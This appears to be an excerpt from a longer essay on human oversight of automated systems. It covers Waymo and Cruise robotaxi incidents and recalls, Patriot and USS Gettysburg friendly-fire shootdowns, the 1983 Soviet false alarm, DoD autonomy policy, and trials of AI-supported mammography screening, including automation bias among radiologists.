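In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company halted freeway service again, recalled 3,871 cars and resumed the service in late June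 with new software. It also gave remote agents more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone, though at 60 mph a car travels 88 feet every second the agent takes to respond.

On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, another Waymo car tried to pass a police "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* says that Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

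California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and will lift the restriction only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November it issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand.

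The DMV's restriction resembles the fence around a factory robot. It protects road workers whether or not anyone understands why the cars drive into their lanes.

### Cruise: when pulling over was the danger

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate in California after a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

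Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car's designers had treated the roadside as the safe place to stop, which makes sense after a minor side impact because a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. But with someone under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. A human driver who felt the impact would probably have got out to look, but the Cruise car had lost track of the woman and had no rule against moving when it could not locate her.

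Remote staff could not have stopped the manoeuvre once it had begun, because it lasted only a few seconds. They could have helped if the car had needed their approval before moving. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped in its lane after hitting the girl and moved to the kerb only when an agent directed it to. A car waiting for approval blocks the lane until somebody answers, but serious collisions are rare enough that this would seldom delay traffic.

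In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits and said one reason was that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

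### Waymo's crash rate and its blind spots

Despite these incidents, Waymo's crash record looks much better than that of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure is less precise because there were so few. Waymo publishes newer figures on its website.

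Waymo employees wrote the study. Outsiders can check part of the work, because federal rules require companies to report robotaxi crashes, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. The human benchmark comes from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. The distance driven was also too short to compare death rates. Americans suffer about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one death over the same distance.

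The study also measures the cars and their remote agents together, so the record overstates what the software can do alone if agents prevent many crashes. The intervention figures that companies refused to give Markey would help to show whether agents do.

A low average and repeated failures in one situation can easily coexist, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Take some invented rates of injury crashes per million miles:

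| Situation | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Everywhere else | 3.99 | 0.80 |
| Total | 4.00 | 0.90 |

Around school buses, these robotaxis are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, but they have 78 percent fewer injury crashes overall. Eliminating the school bus problem would reduce the total only from 0.90 to 0.80. A parent at a bus stop and a city's health department could reasonably judge the same fleet differently.

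Waymo's school bus violations did not raise its crash rate, because none of them led to a collision. Waymo points out that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance were still working as they passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but in one of the Austin cases a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Illegal passes and entries into roadworks should be counted separately, before one of them kills someone.

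Errors in a fleet are also less independent than errors by human drivers. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake can recur on any street until the company corrects it, as when seven cars drove into roadworks on the same day. A good correction then improves every car at once. A traffic citation affects only the driver who receives it, though according to the Austin school district, about 98 percent of drivers who received a school bus citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

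### Engineering for hazards without a broken part

When a car works as designed and still drives past a school bus, engineers can start by limiting where and when it may operate. These limits, called its operational design domain, can exclude freeways, heavy rain or certain hours. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and began a recall four days later. A limit works only if the car can detect when it has reached it. Freeways are on the map, but a flood or a police traffic break can appear anywhere.

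ISO 21448, which covers harm that road vehicles cause without a technical fault, divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers first look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that can make the system behave dangerously. One example is a stopped school bus that the software classifies the car as blocking. They then reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operating limits, and test the result. To find unknown hazards, they drive in varied traffic and run simulations until new ones turn up rarely enough.

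The Good–Turing formula roughly estimates the chance that the next surprising event a robotaxi company records will be of a new kind. The chance is about n₁/N, where N is the number of surprising events recorded so far and n₁ is the number whose kind has been seen only once. If a company had logged 10,000 surprising events, 600 of them one of a kind, the chance would be about 6 percent. The estimate holds only while the cars keep driving in similar conditions, so a company that expands to freeways or a new city has to start collecting again.

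Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal technical contributor, sets out what a safety case must address but doesn't prescribe tests or a pass mark. A safety case for school buses might claim that the car stays stopped while a bus's stop arm is out. It would need evidence that the cameras detect stop arms in rain and low sun, that the car puts no other goal ahead of waiting, that a wrong answer from a remote agent cannot make the car proceed, and that every software release preserves all of this. The Austin incidents contradict the points about waiting and wrong answers from agents.

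UL 4600 also requires companies to monitor whether their claims remain true on the road. For school buses, the natural measure is illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped bus. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters. With that figure, officials could compare the rate before and after the update instead of relying on citation counts.

Machine learning makes each of these claims harder to support. Engineers can trace a requirement in a conventional program to particular lines of code, inspect them and test every branch, but in a neural network, whatever corresponds to "stay stopped for the stop arm" is spread across millions of numerical parameters that mean little individually. Mathematicians can prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel in a given image changes slightly, but not that it recognises every stopped school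 bus, because nobody can define the full set of images that show one. Koopman thinks rare situations with their own rules are where a system trained end to end would struggle. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. Koopman does not claim that this caused the Austin incidents.

Road testing can't fill the gap quickly. A fleet with no deaths needs to drive about 3/r miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below r per mile. For the American average of 1.26 per 100 million miles, that is about 238 million miles. At the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo's fleet in October 2025, this would take more than two years. Waymo released the software that corrected the school bus behaviour 11 weeks after the software that introduced it, or about 22 million miles at that pace. Koopman argues that if the behaviour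 was new, Waymo's earlier miles were weak evidence of how the changed software would act around school buses. Waymo's recall report supports this, since it traces the behaviour to the August release. The earlier miles are still partly relevant because most of the system stays the same from one release to the next, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how relevant they are.

Engineers can also put a simple rule outside the learned system, such as one that holds the brakes while a stop arm is out. This resembles the interlock on a robot's gate, except that a gate switch detects the gate directly, while the car relies on its learned vision system to detect the stop arm. If the vision system misses the arm, the rule does not take effect. A signal sent by the bus would be a more independent check, because a transmitter and a camera seldom fail for the same reason. Such a signal could have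 kept the car in Austin stopped when the agent replied "No".

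## Air defence: seconds to veto a missile launch

Military aircraft have long carried a transmitter like the one that might have stopped the car in Austin. An air defence crew sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army units with Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard.

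### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator watching it intervenes.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the history of its automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, so it has many more chances to mistake one object for another. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived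 too fast for the semi-automatic mode, and crews switched to the automatic one. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, without effect.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft, the second of a pair, was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence,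 as their rules allowed.

The software followed its programmed criteria when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had made the criteria broad to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit did not always display. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only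 if the transponder's Mode 1 function still worked despite the fault.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

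### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

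The interceptor was launched against a missile that did not exist. It used its own seeker for the final approach and hit an F/A-18 that Lt. Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. White died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

In other accounts, including an earlier one by Hawley, the F/A-18 itself was misclassified as a ballistic missile. If the 2017 account is right, better IFF would not have removed the false track, because no aircraft was there to answer a query.

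Standby worked as an improvised interlock, but taking the launchers off standby both prepared them and let them fire. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot about it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, arguing that there was enough evidence to justify aborting it. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

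### Approving the machine's own label

An operator's approval can catch an error only if the operator knows something the software has not taken into account. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol, a track and an unanswered IFF query. The software had chosen the symbol partly because of the track and the missing reply, so looking at them again gave the crew almost no new information. In the earlier formula, m was close to 1. A longer look at the same screen would have helped only if the track changed.

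The number of flights in the wider war, however, suggested that a track was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer an IFF query and missiles never answer, a missile is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft is. But with 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, a silent track is still 40 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft. Identifying it as a missile therefore depends on its flight profile, and criteria broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land provide only weak evidence.

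The Board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so assuming that only one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to respond may be too optimistic. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one per 20,000 friendly sorties, but these made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US crews.

Operators who hesitate more will also let more real missiles through. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against large salvos, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. The Board wanted more operator control because conditions in 2003 were very different from the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for.

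### What the Army and the RAF changed

In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

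The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, but it would not have saved the Tornado if the operators had consented on the same evidence.

Training addresses that problem more directly. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley, using Perrow's term, calls such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable. That seems too forgiving,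 since in a 1992 paper he had anticipated much of what went wrong in 2003.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. Both changes are inexpensive, and either might have alerted the crew that their transponder was not transmitting. Procedures already existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

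*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, looks for the causes further back, in how the armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley makes a related complaint that the US military fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and use. With this process, developers may not learn how crews really use an automatic mode until it is in the field.

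### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known example of a person rejecting a machine's warning comes from the Cold War. In late September 1983 the Soviet Union was on alert. It had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm.

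Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, although real missiles would have needed more time to come into view. He had only a few minutes, but unlike the Patriot crew, he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the system he was checking. Soviet investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

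The false alarm is better documented than Petrov's reasoning. The story became public only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of his former commander, Yury Votintsev. Most of what is known about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave many years after the event. In them he also said that he had not been certain, and had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

It is also unclear how close the alarm came to starting a war. Petrov's job was to report a launch, and his superiors would have decided whether to retaliate. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that retaliation would have required confirmation from several systems. If so, Petrov was one check among several. His judgement is also weak evidence of how often other officers in his position would have been right, since it is a single case that became famous because he was correct.

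### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

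This time the captain decided to fire, but several of his means of identifying aircraft had failed. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was out, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had also reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. They believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. Their displays marked the two jets they fired at as "unknown".

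The strike group's military lawyer was the first person in its command to notice a serious problem, after seeing friendly symbols on a supposed missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet, since both launches happened within about two minutes.

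Investigators blamed the captain most heavily, concluding that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises a lack of joint training and the failure of others on the cruiser to challenge the decision forcefully. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

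The IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships share, and started 15 training initiatives. It relieved the captain of command in January 2025.

Friendly fire has continued in the US conflict with Iran. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that three F-15s went down in a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident in the conflict's early weeks. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The investigation is still open, so it is too early to say whether automation contributed.

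### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A weapon may select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Most such weapons need a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised ones that defend occupied bases and ships against fast or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode is close to what that exemption describes.

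Of these shootdowns, only the 2003 F/A-18 case clearly fails the directive's standard of human judgment, because the director who gave the order did not mean to fire. The captain of the Gettysburg exercised as much judgment as any rule could require, and he still fired on his own side. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) notes that the directive also requires operators to follow the rules of engagement, which the Tornado's attackers did.

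Hawley saw the same weakness in an older requirement for "positive human control", which officials took to mean little more than having somebody at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise concludes that pairing people with machines is not enough to prevent accidents.

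The directive's less quoted provisions, which are more useful here, call for realistic testing, training in the system's limits, and controls that show the system's status and that trained operators can readily understand. A display that made the automatic mode obvious might have saved White, and one that showed the IFF failure might have stopped the Gettysburg's crew from treating the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. Realistic tests with friendly aircraft coming in to land could have exposed the criteria that led the system to misidentify the Tornado. None of these provisions guarantees the operator a second source of identification, which the crews lacked in both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases.

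A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people often confuse the categories of autonomous weapon. Clearer categories would help officials decide which weapons need review, but would not have helped the captain of the Gettysburg, who needed to know that his IFF was not working.

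## Breast cancer screening: radiologists reading with AI

Radiologists search mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for early signs of cancer. They have more time than air defence operators do, and in most of Europe a second person looks at the same image. Almost all the women they screen are healthy; in southern Sweden, about 5 in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer.

### Two radiologists and a machine

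Double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, is standard in European programmes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German version in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The two radiologists work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes the second opinion less independent.

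A second radiologist finds some cancers that the first misses, but doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, an increase of roughly a tenth. Even with double reading, some women whose mammograms were judged clear are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. In 20 to 30 percent of these "interval cancers", the earlier mammogram already showed highly suspicious signs.

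AI can mark suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check, or sort mammograms by risk so that two radiologists read only the riskier ones. It can also replace one of the two radiologists. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tried this, and Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI and one radiologist found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls. The same study tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, but a high enough risk score sent a mammogram to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

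In all these arrangements, the AI and the radiologists judge the same image, and a rule combines their judgements. The arrangements differ in when a radiologist learns the AI's result. A radiologist who sees it before deciding may go along with it.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

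| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests.

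The supposed AI's suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the test cases. Inexperienced radiologists missed about 80 percent of the wrong suggestions and gave a wrong rating in about 20 percent of the cases where the suggestion was right. The formula for a human check, p·m + (1 − p)·f, puts their overall error rate at 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20, or about 38 percent. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced group's error rate was about 29 percent, barely below the supposed AI's 30 percent. BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories, though, so many of these errors would not have meant a missed cancer.

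The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and includes no unaided readings, so it can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms by themselves. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms that marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). For scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

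Advice from a language model might be harder to resist because it comes in fluent, confident sentences. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw a numerical risk estimate with an explicit "AI interpretation", which was sometimes wrong. The simulation scored the residents' BI-RADS category separately from their plan for the patient, which is useful because a doctor can pick the wrong category and still order the right test. It counted every answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the resident would have made alone. The aneurysm experiment's comparison with unaided readings is therefore a better guide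 to how much harm the advice does.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI in Sweden's national screening programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 opted out. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in. The radiologists knew, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

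In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The software failed in 342 cases, and those mammograms went to ordinary double reading. Because a mammogram can wait for another radiologist, a screening clinic has a safe state to fall back on when the software fails, which an airliner lacks.

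| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those without it, with a plausible range of 9 to 51 percent, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The 76 extra cancers came with only seven more false alarms. Finding more cancers can mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them. The greatest concern is low-grade cancer that has not invaded the surrounding tissue, but the AI group had no more of these cancers than the group without AI.

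*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had set out to show that AI would cause at most 20 percent more interval cancers, and the result met that limit, with a plausible range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers among 106,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports that AI reduces them by 12 percent. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but these differences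 could be chance too.

Counting cancers found at screening and interval cancers together, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance. The rest are probably cancers that reading without AI would have missed until a later screening, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The next screening round should help distinguish these, since earlier detection now would leave fewer cancers to find then. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. These figures are hard to interpret until the next round's results are available, because detecting harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity.

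Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40 under double reading. Invasive lobular cancers can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. The difference may well be due to chance, but the overall gain could hide a real weakness in detecting this type, just as a robotaxi company's low crash rate can hide a poor record around school buses.

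### Sending the second radiologist where the cancers are

MASAI nearly halved the reading work by removing the second reading from 92 percent of the mammograms. Lång and colleagues counted the cancers found at each level of risk among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | 1 |
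| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 2 |

Mammograms with a score of 10 made up 7 percent of the total and contained 85 percent of the cancers found. If a second radiologist catches the same share of the first radiologist's misses at every level of risk, an hour of second reading prevents more than 70 times as many misses among these mammograms as among the rest.

Sorting also counters people's tendency to miss rare targets, because a radiologist working through the high-risk list sees a cancer every 14 mammograms instead of every 200 or so. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to exploit this, expecting radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew the risk was high and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low.

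The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about the riskiest 1 percent of women as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 39 percent. Among the first 189 women recalled after such a flag, 136 had cancer. Nobody has yet published how many of the flagged women who were not recalled later developed cancer.

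The danger is in the low scores. If the AI gives a cancer a score of 3, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, knowing that the risk is supposed to be low, and may not have seen a cancer with that score for months. The table can't show such misses because it lists only the cancers somebody found. Missed cancers would appear later as interval cancers, so the trial's result for those is especially important. It found no sign of an overall increase in interval cancers, though single reading may still have missed some cancers with low scores.

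### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

Germany's PRAIM study (Eisemann et al.) covered 461,818 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, at 12 sites. It did not assign them to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use viewing software with AI support, and a woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it.

The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal". It also had a safety net for highly suspicious ones. An alert appeared only if the radiologist had already read the mammogram and judged it unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. This makes it harder for the radiologist to rely on the AI, because they have to judge the mammogram before seeing the AI's result.

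After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because in the raw data the AI group had only 8 percent more cancers per woman and 16 percent more recalls.

Radiologists' choices skewed the groups. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once. As a result, more of the suspicious cases ended up in the group without AI. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight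 to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

This method can balance only the factors the researchers included. If radiologists also switched software because a particular mammogram looked worrying, the adjustment would not fully remove the effect. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by running the analysis on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero. The result, 0.8 percent, is reassuring, but the plausible range for the bias ran from about 10 percent too low to 12 percent too high. PRAIM therefore supports MASAI's finding that radiologists detect more cancers with AI, and shows it across many more radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. It is weaker evidence for the size of the gain, and neither study can yet show whether AI saves lives.

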